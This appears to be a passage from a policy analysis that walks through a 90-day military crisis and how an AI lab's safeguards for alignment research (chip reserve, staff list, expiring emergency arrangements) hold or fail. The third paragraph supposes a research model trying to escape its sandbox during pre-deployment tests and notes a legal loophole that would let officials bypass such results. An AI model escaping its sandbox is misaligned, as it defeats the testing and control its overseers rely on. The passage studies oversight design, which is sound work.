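| Days | What happens | How the safeguards do | Pace of alignment work |
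|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Two navies clash, and the lab agrees to help protect the power grid | The reserve holds, and alignment research gives up one unit | 80% |
| 4–40 | The government asks for six alignment supervisors | The staff list allows two, but the other four volunteer | 70% |
| 41–60 | A priority order to the lab's cloud supplier takes half the reserved chips | The reserve fails | 40% |
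| 61–90 | The government moves its work to its own computers, and the supplier returns the chips | Separate compute restores the reserve | 70% |

The reserve takes effect first because the lab's scheduling software can enforce it before anyone meets. The staff list is the first safeguard to fail. Over the 90 days, the lab does about 57 days of normal alignment work, so it loses 33. Without safeguards, a lab that diverted its alignment chips first would have lost all 90. A priority rating for the reserve would have saved six of the 33 days, and keeping the four volunteers would have saved about seven. Doing both would have saved nearly 15.

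Suppose the military asks for a research model on day 10 of a crisis, and the model tries to leave its sandbox during the three days of minimum tests. The law lets no official waive that result, so the military has to keep using an older model. But if the law covers only "fielding", it will have the same gap as the autonomous weapons directive, and officials could get around it by calling the mission an experiment. To close that gap, the law would have to cover any use on a live network.

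The lab's board and the official renew the emergency arrangements on days 30 and 60, signing within minutes both times. The ceasefire comes on day 89. Nobody renews the arrangements on day 90, so they expire, and the chips and borrowed staff go back to the lab the next morning. Without an expiry date, the lab might have kept a small cut to alignment research in place for years, and the research could have lost more work that way than in the crisis.
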